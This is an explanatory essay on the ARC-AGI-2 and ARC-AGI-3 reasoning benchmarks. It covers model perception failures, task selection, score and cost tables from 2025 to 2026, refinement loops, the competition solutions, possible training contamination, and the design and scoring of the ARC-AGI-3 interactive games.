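Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025), in *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, asked models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe grids from five public ARC-AGI-2 tasks without solving them. In task 13e47133, where coloured dots grow into spirals inside irregular regions, models often misread the positions of the dots and described the regions as plain rectangles. When one grid was presented as rows of unspaced digits, the model placed a green cell one column too far to the right, but it located the cell correctly when spaces separated the digits. Adding an image to the text also made its answers more accurate. The way a grid is encoded shouldn't matter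 this much in a pure test of reasoning.

But another of the five tasks, 142ca369, is easy to perceive but conceptually difficult. L-shaped objects fire beams that bounce off coloured mirrors and change colour. Beams cross in the test input but never in the examples, and Wen and colleagues say a solver can handle this by knowing that light beams pass through each other. The task arguably relies on a fact about light that goes beyond Core Knowledge.

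*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) goes further, attributing about 80% of failures on three sets of ARC-like puzzles to misperception, based on a reading of the models' reasoning. The researchers also had a model describe each image of a puzzle separately, so that the descriptions could not give away the rule, and then solve the puzzle using both the descriptions and the images. This raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC, a set of smaller ARC-like puzzles.

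This result does not generalize well to the scores above, because Wang and colleagues used older models and did not test ARC-AGI-2. They also gave the models pictures, whereas ARC Prize sends arrays of numbers. Even with the descriptions, GPT-4o failed four-fifths of the Mini-ARC puzzles, though misperception still caused most of those failures.

A model that read every grid perfectly would still show only one kind of reasoning on this test. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that ARC measures reasoning about visual and spatial relations, whereas scientific reasoning almost always involves stating hypotheses in language. It also argues that leaving language out makes the test fair to people but may make it unfair to language models.

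*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined the rules that reasoning models wrote down for puzzles from ConceptARC, a related test, and found that accuracy can also overstate how well models grasp the abstractions behind the puzzles.

### Missing abilities, or tasks chosen because models fail?

ARC Prize wrote in June that such uniformly poor results "strongly suggest" that all reasoning models share the same limitations. But a test-maker can produce a drop like this just by selecting tasks. If a model solves 80 of 100 tasks and the test-maker discards those 80, its score falls to zero, even though the model and the remaining tasks are unchanged. Selection can also change which system looks best. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) took a language test with eight parts and ranked 55 models on every combination of four parts. Six different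 models came first, depending on the combination.

The 4% estimate for o3-preview shows how much the selection of tasks mattered. ARC Prize based it on tasks carried over from ARC-AGI-1, a test on which the same configuration had scored 75.7%. Because these were old puzzles, new kinds of puzzle can't explain the fall. The removal of tasks solved in 2020 can't explain it either. If o3-preview could solve 76 of 100 tasks, including all 49 that the 2020 entrants had solved, then removing those 49 would still leave it solving 27 of the other 51, or 53%.

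So the tasks carried over must have been much harder for o3-preview than the average ARC-AGI-1 task. One example is 0934a4d8, a damaged mosaic with a hole to fill. *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (2025) lists it among the tasks that o3-preview failed even at high compute, and it is now in the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. Reflecting the mosaic gives the missing piece in the examples, but in the test the reflected area lies partly outside the grid, so the solver has to notice that part of the pattern also has rotational symmetry.

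Moving the tasks that people found easy into the training set would also have removed many that o3-preview could solve, so part of the drop may reflect difficulty that people and models share. The designers did not necessarily pick tasks just because o3-preview had failed them.

The released o3, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 all came out after the launch and still failed more than 90% of the tasks, which is part of the evidence for a real weakness in the models. If the designers had merely collected the accidental mistakes of the models they studied, new models of similar ability should have avoided many of them. People solved most of the tasks they tried, so the puzzles were not simply defective.

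The designers' diagnosis also has some later support. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) lists public tasks that a much stronger solver still failed. In one, 88e364bc, a legend gives directions of movement, and the solver has to trace the moves through several separate areas. The task combines reading symbols with applying rules in sequence, as the designers had described.

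The 2025 scores cannot measure how large the weakness was, because the designers decided how many hard tasks to include. Chollet and colleagues illustrate their task types with examples but give no scores by type. A better test would use two groups of new tasks, matched for grid size and human difficulty, where only one group requires interpreting symbols. If the designers did not screen either group against models, a lower score on the symbolic tasks would be evidence of a specific weakness in interpreting symbols.

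ARC Prize went further and concluded that AGI still needed new ideas. Its ARC-AGI-2 page said that "log-linear scaling", in which each doubling of computation adds a similar gain in performance, would not be enough. Scores near zero are weak evidence for this because they show almost nothing about how fast performance rises with computation. The models' shared limitation could have been one of degree, such as how many steps that depended on one another they could complete without a mistake. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for a commercial model and 54% for a system built around another commercial model.

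## Mid-2025 to December 2026: how ARC-AGI-2 was solved

In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored about 16% on ARC-AGI-2, nearly twice the score of the best model in ARC Prize's June results. By December 2026, one commercial model had reached 95.8% on the semi-private tasks, and four competition teams had passed 85% on the private ones with systems that ran offline.

### The scores and what they cost

When ARC Prize reviewed the year in December 2025, the best commercial model it had verified was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. Poetiq, an AI company, had built software around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that raised the model's score from 31% to 54%, at about $30 per task.

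GPT-5.5 was the first verified commercial model to reach 85%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (23 April 2026) gives its score as 85.0%, up from 73.3% for GPT-5.4. The previous leader, Gemini 3 Deep Think, had scored 84.6%, according to the DeepLearning.AI news article *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. The difference amounts to half a task out of 120, but GPT-5.5 cost $1.87 per task and Deep Think cost $13.62.

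Three months later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 90.4% for Anthropic's model at its highest reasoning setting. ARC Prize called this competitive with earlier leaders, so at least one other model had probably come close to 90% in the meantime. The highest scores in *Results*, ARC Prize's running table, date from November 2026.

| Date | System | Hidden set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
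| November 2025 | NVARC, Kaggle winner | Private | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | Semi-private | 54% | about $30 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | 85.0% | $1.87 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | 90.4% | not given |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | Semi-private | 61.4% | $0.04 |
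| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Semi-private | 95.8% | not given |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, Kaggle winner | Private | 91.25% | about $0.42 (contest limit) |

DeepSeek's model beat Poetiq's score of eight months earlier at about 1/750 of the cost. Its score still depended heavily on test-time compute. ARC Prize measured the same weights at 46% on the low reasoning setting, 56% on high and 61.4% on the maximum.

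ARC-AGI-2 can no longer rank the strongest models. GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (94.2%) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (93.8%) are within two or three tasks of one another, and each score has a standard error of about two points from chance alone. Weaker models' scores still differ widely. Among those ARC Prize tested in October and November 2026, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9% and Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 23.5%.

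On ARC-AGI-2, two models from the AI company Thinking Machines, Inkling 2 Small and Inkling 2 Mini, scored 81.7% and 49.3%. That is a gap of 32 points, compared with 12 on ARC-AGI-1. If Mini is just a smaller model trained in the same way, size still mattered a great deal on the harder puzzles. But the company may have trained the two differently, and we can't tell from the scores how much of the gap is due to size.

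### Refinement loops around commercial models

ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". In a refinement loop, a system proposes a solution to one task, then repeatedly checks it against feedback and revises it. Greenblatt had used a round of revision in 2024, and Berman had evolved programs over several generations.

Take task 1ae2feb7 from the previous section, where colours nearer the red line paint over those further away. Suppose an example contains the row with three yellow squares and two blue ones, and the model's first program paints the colours in the wrong order:

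```
correct row        B . B Y B . B . B Y
program's output   Y . B Y B . Y . B Y
```

The software runs the program on the example, compares the rows and finds that columns 1 and 7 should be blue. It puts the program and the mismatch into a new prompt, and the model reverses the painting order. Once the program reproduces every example, the software runs it on the test input. All the feedback comes from the examples, so the loop doesn't need the test answer. The loop can still fail if the program reproduces every example but uses a rule that gives the wrong test output.

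Poetiq's system works much like this. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes how the system guides a commercial model to write code for each puzzle, runs and checks the code, and has the model fix errors. It then combines several independent runs to make the answer more reliable. For Gemini 3 Pro, the system raised the cost per task about 38-fold and cut the share of wrong answers from 69% to 46%. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task, which suggests the method didn't depend on one model.

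Another loop from 2025, Eric Pang's, wrote Python and built up a library of reusable program parts, as Chollet had suggested in 2019. Berman's new version, also from 2025, evolved plain-English instructions instead of code. English can express visual rules that are awkward to program, but a computer can't execute it exactly, so a language model has to follow the instructions before the system can check the result.

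A loop can also improve the model itself. SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, searches for programs and then fine-tunes the language model on the record of that search. It solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 without a handwritten library of grid operations or a collection of human solutions.

Berman had already made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more reliable on the first version of ARC by adding such loops from outside. A year later, ARC Prize presented it as a new finding that developers could make the commercial models of late 2025 meaningfully more reliable in the same way. The method wasn't new for ARC puzzles, but the underlying models could now write programs for puzzles with several interacting rules.

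An observer objected that Poetiq's approach was specific to ARC and might not transfer to practical work. Poetiq replied that the puzzle solver was specialized but the larger system behind it was meant for general use. ARC Prize also considered the loops of the time domain-specific, though it expected AI companies to build general versions into their models. GPT-5.5 later beat Poetiq's score by 31 points at about one-sixteenth of the price. That fits the forecast, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement what produced the improvement on ARC.

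ARC Prize also counts long chains of reasoning as refinement. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 found that a proposed answer broke one of the puzzle's requirements and re-examined the layout. Unlike in Poetiq's loop, the model checks its own work in words, and it can be wrong about whether an answer fits.

### NVARC and the ARC Prize 2025

Entries to the 2025 competition could not use commercial models. Chollet and colleagues report that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries between March and November, about as many as in 2024. NVARC won with 24.03% on the private set, far below 85%. The ARChitects came second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%. The next two teams scored below 7%.

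NVARC consisted of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, who fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters. NVIDIA's announcement places the team's score of 24.03% on the public leaderboard, but ARC Prize lists it as the private result, which decides the prizes.

NVARC first trained its model extensively on generated puzzles. Li and colleagues had also used generated puzzles in 2024. During the contest, NVARC adapted the model to each puzzle with an improved version of the ARChitects' test-time training. It also combined the model with components based on a much smaller network, the Tiny Recursive Model.

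The ARChitects replaced their winning model from the year before, which wrote the answer cell by cell, with a masked-diffusion model. The new model starts with the answer's cells hidden and fills them in over several passes, so it doesn't have to fix the top left corner before working on the rest. It also represents the grid in two dimensions, which addresses the weakness Bober-Irizar had described in 2024, when models received a grid as one long line. The change helped considerably, according to ARC Prize, but the team still finished 7.5 points behind NVARC.

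NVARC did well for its cost, since Gemini 3 Pro scored only seven points more and cost four times as much per task. But both were far below the 75% success rate of the people in ARC Prize's study. After a year of work on generated puzzles and test-time training, the methods that had led on ARC-AGI-1 solved only a quarter of ARC-AGI-2.

In its December 2025 review, ARC Prize wrote that closing the remaining accuracy gap was mainly an engineering problem, while closing the efficiency gap still required "science and ideas".

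### A network with seven million parameters

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won the 2025 paper prize of $50,000 for the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which repeatedly revises a draft of the answer grid. TRM has about seven million parameters, roughly 1/570 as many as NVARC's main model. It isn't a language model and doesn't write out its reasoning.

The network works with three things: the puzzle *x*, its current answer *y*, and a set of numbers *z* that serves as scratch paper. It first updates the scratch paper several times and then uses it to revise the answer:

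$$z \leftarrow f(x,y,z)\quad\text{repeated } n \text{ times},\qquad\text{then}\qquad y \leftarrow f(y,z)$$

In both formulas, *f* is the same small network. The model repeats the procedure up to 16 times, starting each round from the previous round's answer and scratch paper, so it can correct earlier mistakes. By reusing a few layers many times, TRM can carry out the kind of long calculation that a large network does with many different layers. With so few parameters, it also has less room to memorize its training examples.

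TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The second score is similar to those of commercial reasoning models from June 2025, such as o3 (6.5%) and Claude Opus 4 (8.6%). This is strong evidence that reaching this level on the puzzles didn't require a huge model or knowledge of language. But TRM only solves ARC-like problems it has been trained for, while o3 could also write software or answer questions about history.

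Vakde's small network from the o3 section did about equally well, scoring 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters, which start at random values. It trains only on the puzzle it has to solve, for about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. It is trained to find the shortest description of the puzzle, on the theory that the rule behind the examples makes a short description possible. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

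CompressARC is an unusually clean case for Chollet's formula because its only experience is a few pairs of grids. Whatever Liao and Gu built into the network's design still counts as prior knowledge. Its scores are low, but practice on other puzzles can't explain them.

### Four teams pass 85%

The 2026 competition was the last to use ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize offered $700,000 on this track and decided in advance that the top score would win the grand prize, since the money could not carry over to another year. The target was still 85% on the private tasks within Kaggle's computing limits.

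Four teams reached it and shared a $150,000 bonus. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with a score of 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that the foundation released on 4 December. Tufa Labs came second. Chen won about $450,000 in all, including prizes for papers. The contest had also grown, to 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries across the ARC-AGI-2 track and a parallel ARC-AGI-3 track.

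Chen beat the threshold by a more convincing margin than o3 had on the first version. With 120 tasks, a score of 91.25% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so Chen's score was more than two standard errors above the threshold. It was also well above the human average of 75%.

The winning solutions are open source, but neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains how Chen's system works. Faisal credits the year's overall progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but these terms are broad enough to cover nearly everything entrants had tried since 2024.

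A more detailed description exists of another system at about this level. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes coding agents, language models that write programs, run them and continue from the results. The agents use Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and work on a puzzle as follows:

1. Several agents receive the puzzle independently. Each has its own workspace, where it writes programs that turn the example inputs into their outputs and tests them.
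2. A further agent, the refiner, inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answer grids.

This is close to what Greenblatt did with GPT-4o in 2024, but his software sampled thousands of programs by a fixed procedure, while these agents choose what to test next. The refiner can edit the answer grid directly, so the system isn't limited to what its programs can express. Li and colleagues had already found that program writers and grid predictors tend to solve different puzzles.

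Much of the work went into making the model fit in memory. The contest machine had four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each, or 96 gigabytes in total. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model's 176 billion parameters would take up about 350 gigabytes. The model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. Frieder's system leaves out some of the experts and stores the rest at three bits per parameter. At that size, even the full model would take up only about 66 gigabytes. Storing parameters this coarsely damages a model, so the compressed version was trained further to imitate the original.

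Time was also short, since a Kaggle run covers both hidden sets, or 240 tasks, in twelve hours, an average of three minutes per task. To save time, a small helper model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them together instead of producing them one at a time. The system also saves an agent's state while one of its programs runs, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the entire session afterwards. It moves part of that saved state to the computer's ordinary memory to leave room on the graphics processors for other agents.

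Finally, the system recorded its agents' actions, and these records could serve as reinforcement learning data. One of the final entries on the ARC-AGI-2 track used weights trained this way.

The best ARC-AGI-2 entry scored 87.22% on Kaggle's public leaderboard. That leaderboard uses the semi-private tasks, so the score doesn't establish that the entry's team was one of the four above 85%. The team may be Tufa Labs, which won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, close to the 75.56% that Frieder also reports on that track's public leaderboard, but this is only a guess from the numbers.

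Frieder concludes that the result came from many complementary choices in design, inference and training, rather than a single breakthrough. This counts against ARC Prize's view a year earlier that efficiency needed new science. The parts Frieder lists, including compression, faster decoding and reinforcement learning, are mostly engineering, and they brought a large model within a budget of about 42 cents per task. But that budget covers only the contest run. Frieder's team started with a general model that another developer had trained at its own expense, and NVARC had no access in 2025 to a comparable model that could be compressed this far.

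The strongest evidence about scaling comes from comparing 2025 with 2026. NVARC won in 2025 with a small model that used intensive practice on puzzles and test-time training, scoring 24%. In 2026, a much larger pretrained model that could write and test code scored 87% on similar hardware. The later system also had reinforcement learning and a better procedure, so the gain can't be attributed to size alone. Still, general progress in language models seems to have contributed far more than another year of tuning NVARC's approach would have.

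### Solvers without a language model

Two other results from 2026 show how far entrants could get without such a model. A network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, according to Faisal. It was about 50 times smaller than NVARC's main model but scored nearly 12 points higher, although the two scores come from different hidden sets. "From scratch" means the network wasn't first trained on ordinary text. It may still have been trained on a vast number of generated puzzles, since Faisal doesn't say what the training data were. If so, the result is impressive for the network's small size but not for learning from little experience.

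AlexNot uses no neural network at all. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, present it as a test of how much purely symbolic methods can do. Like the 2020 winner, Icecuber, it searches for programs. But instead of requiring a program to fit the examples exactly, it prefers the one that compresses them best. This means minimizing a sum:

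$$\text{length of the program}+\text{length of the corrections it still needs}$$

If a 20-bit program leaves six cells wrong and each correction takes 10 bits, the total is 80 bits, so a 40-bit program that gets every cell right is the better explanation. Scoring programs by this total also lets the search build on one that is partly right, which an all-or-nothing check would discard. AlexNot improves its candidates by evolution, using pattern-matchers for basic notions such as objects to guide the search towards changes that are likely to help.

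It solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation tasks, or 13.33%. It used 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task, at a cost of $0.000035, which is over 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC. Case and Danger call the score on par with the top three of 2025, but it matches only third place, and those teams earned their scores on private tasks. The result is still respectable, and it shows that search without learning could do more than its 2020 record suggested, because ARC Prize had kept every task that a 2020 entry had solved out of the evaluation sets.

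AlexNot takes under five minutes to process all 240 hidden tasks, so Case and Danger could run NVARC's solution in the remaining time. The combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Case and Danger take this as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better combined than alone. NVARC's 24.03% was a private score, so the exact gain from adding AlexNot is uncertain, but the improvement is consistent with what Li and colleagues found in 2024.

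Case and Danger want the field to include more symbolic AI, but not to return to purely symbolic AI. They argue that people can read and check the programs that AlexNot finds. The same approach also rediscovered known differential equations from noisy measurements, so it has some use outside grid puzzles.

The best system without a language model scored 35.69%, well below 85% and less than half of what the language-model agents scored on the same leaderboard.

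### Had the models practised?

ARC Prize thinks scores rose partly because models had been trained on ARC data. While verifying Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours used on ARC's website. The model had received only arrays of numbers, and ARC Prize's instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The foundation inferred that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

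ARC Prize proposed that a new type of overfitting was affecting scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Ordinarily, an overfitted model has memorized particular examples and fails on new ones. In this case, the model would also do well on new puzzles, because they resemble the many public ones it has trained on. The foundation could not tell whether companies were doing this on purpose or how much it helped.

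The colour codes are good evidence that Gemini recognized the format, but weaker evidence that it had practised on the puzzles. The same codes appear in viewers, notebooks and discussions online, and a model could learn them from code that draws the grids, without ever solving a task. Recognizing the format could still help, since ARC puzzles often involve symmetry, enclosed shapes or a legend. Companies also had a reason to train for the test. By late 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported ARC scores when describing new models.

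ARC Prize enforces a rule that companies must not keep the semi-private tasks, which makes it less likely that models already knew the answers. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on that Anthropic model because the company's retention rules would have exposed the hidden puzzles. The foundation said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the puzzles, and by August its tables included Fable 5.

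Chen's offline program still scored 91.25% on the better-protected private tasks. The teams got repeated feedback during the contest, but it came from the semi-private set. Unless the private tasks leaked, the program had to work out answers that neither Chen nor the model had seen. Leaked answers are therefore an implausible explanation for how ARC-AGI-2 was solved, even if they helped some commercial models a little.

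The public tasks offer another check for memorization, since their answers had been online for over a year. Claude Opus 5, at its highest setting, solved 114 of the 120 public evaluation tasks, or 95%, compared with 90.4% on the semi-private set. The 4.6-point gap exceeds the 3 points that ARC Prize tolerates in outside submissions, but it could be due to chance, since the difference has a standard error of about 3.3 points. Memorized answers can't have raised the public score by much more than the gap, and the semi-private score doesn't include the public tasks.

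DeepSeek V4 Flash also shows little sign of recalling the public answers. It failed task 13e47133, which has spirals in irregular regions, at all three reasoning settings. It solved the light-beam puzzle, 142ca369, and the damaged mosaic, 0934a4d8, at the high setting but failed both at the low and maximum settings. A model that had memorized the answers should solve them consistently. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 1ae2feb7 at every setting. The designers had chosen that puzzle, about coloured cells and their spacing, to show how models fail when rules interact.

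However, hidden sets can't rule out that a model practiced on similar puzzles. The more alike ARC-AGI-2's three evaluation sets are, the better the public one works as practice for the other two. A model trained on puzzles of this kind would do equally well on all three, so comparing its scores wouldn't reveal this training.

Chollet had tried to avoid this risk in 2019 by using handmade tasks and a wide variety of possible rules, but these gave less protection than he had hoped. Li and colleagues showed that developers could mass-produce useful puzzles, and NVARC won a competition partly with generated ones. SOAR and Frieder's system also used their own recorded attempts as practice material.

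In Chollet's formula, such practice lowers a system's measured intelligence in two ways. It adds to the experience in the denominator, and it reduces the generalization difficulty because training has already supplied more of the solution. By his definition, a score of 95% after millions of similar puzzles would therefore indicate much less intelligence than the same score after a few hundred. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from the leaderboard, which shows the cost of answering but not the amount of practice.

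But practice alone wasn't enough. NVARC had plenty of generated puzzles and still failed three-quarters of the private tasks. Scores went above 85% only after stronger general models arrived, and those models also improved at writing software and at mathematics over the same period, which training on coloured grids would hardly explain. Practice and general improvement probably both contributed, but nobody outside the companies can work out how much each did.

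Researchers could narrow this down in two ways. The cheaper is to give models the same hidden puzzles in an unfamiliar form, for instance by replacing ARC's ten digits with arbitrary letters that change from puzzle to puzzle. A sharp drop in scores would mean the models had relied heavily on recognizing the format. The other way is to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training data include ARC-like puzzles. A small drop in either experiment would favour general ability, although the first would not detect the effect of practice that had taught the model rules independent of the digits.

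ARC Prize chose to change the test. It wrote in its December 2025 review that benchmark design would have to adapt, and by then it had spent six months building games for ARC-AGI-3.

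## March 2026: ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It consists of small turn-based video games with no explanation of the rules, the goal or what the buttons do. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported first results of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The gap was real, but the two percentages measure different things.

### What static puzzles leave out

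In a grid puzzle, the solver has all the information it needs from the start. ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt pointed out in his talk *Measuring AGI* (2025) that such a puzzle can't test whether a system knows how to look for information. In a game, the player has to choose what to try and learn from the result. Chollet had already suggested an interactive test in 2019.

Researchers had tested AI on video games for years, but Kamradt thought the usual games were poor tests of learning. Anthropic's Claude had played Pokémon in public and got stuck in one place for three days. Finishing the game would not have shown how much it learned by playing, because it had seen a lot of material about Pokémon in training. Atari games, another common test, guide the player with frequent rewards and have no hidden set of games. Kamradt followed Chollet's 2019 guidelines and proposed that a system should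 beat 100 games that neither it nor its developer had seen.

The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, lists four abilities that the games should require:

- **Exploration:** trying actions to find out how the game works.
- **Modelling:** turning those observations into an account of the game that predicts what will happen next.
- **Goal-setting:** working out what to aim for when nobody has stated the goal.
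- **Planning and execution:** finding a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and changing it if something unexpected happens.

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 already required modelling. The games add the other three, but the score doesn't separate them. A model that fails a level may have misunderstood the controls, pursued the wrong goal or planned badly, and someone has to watch the replay to find out which.

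### One game, step by step

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells, and many games use only some of these. According to ARC Prize's interface documentation, four of the keys roughly correspond to up, down, left and right, while the fifth might rotate an object or pick something up. The game shows which controls are available, but not where a click will have an effect.

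ls20, one of the public games, takes place on a map with walls. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, explains its rules, which a player might discover like this:

1. Press a key and see what moves. One small object does, so that is probably the player's piece.
2. Notice that a row of purple dots near the top is getting shorter. The dots show how much energy is left, and the player has to finish before it runs out.
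3. Move the piece over other objects. Some of them change a symbol's colour, shape or rotation.
4. Compare this symbol with the one on the target square. Reaching the target completes the level only if the two match.
5. Plan a route that makes the right changes and still reaches the target in time.

The first level of every game is a tutorial, easy enough that random play sometimes completes it. Later levels add rules and combine them with earlier ones. In ls20, a player may have to check whether the energy left after one detour is enough for the next. The games are turn-based, so nothing changes while the player thinks, and neither a person's thinking time nor a model's reasoning counts as an action.

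Sawtell-Rickson wrote partial solvers for two of the public games and found that 80% of the code dealt with reading the screen. ChatGPT could describe a screen from ls20 and make reasonable guesses about its objects, but it misidentified the one the player controlled. Shown the screen after one action, it reported changes that had not happened and missed some that had. The designers wanted the games to test reasoning, not perception, but a model needs to see what its last action did in order to learn the rules.

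### The preview of July 2025

Eight months before the full launch, ARC Prize released ls20 and two other games, ft09 and vc33, and held a 30-day contest on three hidden games. In ft09 the player matches patterns, and in vc33 the player moves volume between containers to bring objects to the right height. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that more than 1,200 people played over 3,900 games and that most of them won.

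The contest received 12 entries, and ARC Prize ran eight of them on the hidden games. These four had the most interesting results:

| Agent | Method | Score | Levels completed | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Network that predicts which actions will change the screen | 12.58% | 18 | 255,964 |
| Fluxonian | Language model with a small programming language | 8.04% | 5 | 11,890 |
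| Blind Squirrel | Map of the screens seen so far | 6.71% | 13 | 109,108 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Map of the screens seen so far | 3.64% | 12 | 278,158 |

StochasticGoose won the preview competition. In the game vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks that did nothing before it learned which parts of the screen responded. Teams were ranked by how many levels they completed, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, so Blind Squirrel came second even though Fluxonian had a higher score. Fluxonian completed fewer than half as many levels as Blind Squirrel, but the score also took account of how many actions an agent used.

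ARC Prize concluded that some preview games were too easy to beat by trying things at random, the same flaw that the 2020 contest had exposed in ARC-AGI-1. The foundation decided to make later games more resistant to random play. It also decided to limit the number of actions, partly because some replays had grown to tens of gigabytes. At players' request, it added an undo button and a clear list of the available controls.

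### How the foundation built and checked the games

ARC Prize set up its own game studio. The designers could assume only Core Knowledge, so the games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real things such as keys, and don't rely on conventions such as green meaning "go". Each game had to have at least six levels and several mechanics, and could not just scale up a single idea from level to level.

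Each game also had to be unlike existing video games and the other games in the set. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

This is a fairly weak test. Suppose each game takes 400 lines to solve separately, or 800 in total. The pair fails only if a joint program needs 400 lines or fewer, which would mean the second game required almost no extra code. If the two solutions share 300 lines, the joint program needs 500 and the pair passes, even though three-quarters of each solution also works for the other game.

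To rule out winning by luck, the studio ran random players for up to a million steps and required that they beat no level after the tutorial. It also built a graph of each level, with a node for every state and an arrow for every action, to estimate how often random play would win. The limit was one win in 10,000 tries. Random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries, about 28 times the limit. The exception makes sense for a tutorial, but it means that passing a first level is weak evidence of a system's ability.

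The foundation tested the games on people, usually about ten per game, at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one try at each game and about 20 minutes to complete it. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people had completed every level without help.

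ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. The figures for all the games add up to 145 completed plays out of 342, or 42%. The real rate is probably somewhat lower, because the foundation didn't count anyone who gave up within 30 actions and excluded participants who rushed through the games with little effort. As with ARC-AGI-2, the human score of "100%" is not an average.

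The benchmark has 135 games: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The hidden games outnumber the public ones by more than four to one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. The designers also made the hidden games unlike the public ones, with little overlap in mechanics, so that practice on similar games would help less than it had with the earlier versions.

The technical paper describes the hidden games as significantly harder than the public ones, for both people and AI. But ARC Prize's current testing policy treats the semi-private games as easier than the public ones. If the hidden games are easier, a model that does equally well on both sets could still have benefited from having seen the public games.

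### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 is scored by Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), which compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a person takes. The count includes actions spent exploring, so it roughly measures how much experience the system needed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation expected before the launch that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more actions than people.

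If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the system's number of actions, a completed level scores

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum. An uncompleted level scores zero. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on:

$$\text{game score}=\frac{1\cdot S_1+2\cdot S_2+\dots+n\cdot S_n}{1+2+\dots+n}$$

The overall score is the plain average over all games.

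In a game with five levels, an agent might match the human baseline on level 1, take twice as many actions on levels 2 to 4, and fail level 5.

| Level | Weight | Actions compared with baseline | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Same | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Twice | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | Twice | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | Twice | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
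| **Total** | **15** | | | **3.25** |

The agent completed four of the five levels but scores only 3.25/15, or 21.7%. If the formula did not square the ratio, levels 2 to 4 would each score 0.5, and the total would be 5.5/15, or 36.7%. Real games are usually longer. According to *Schema* (2026), the 25 public games have 183 levels, or about seven each.

The weights make the tutorial count for less, because an agent might pass it by luck. Squaring the ratio discourages brute force. Without squaring, an agent that used twice as many actions as a person would still get half credit, which the designers considered too generous.

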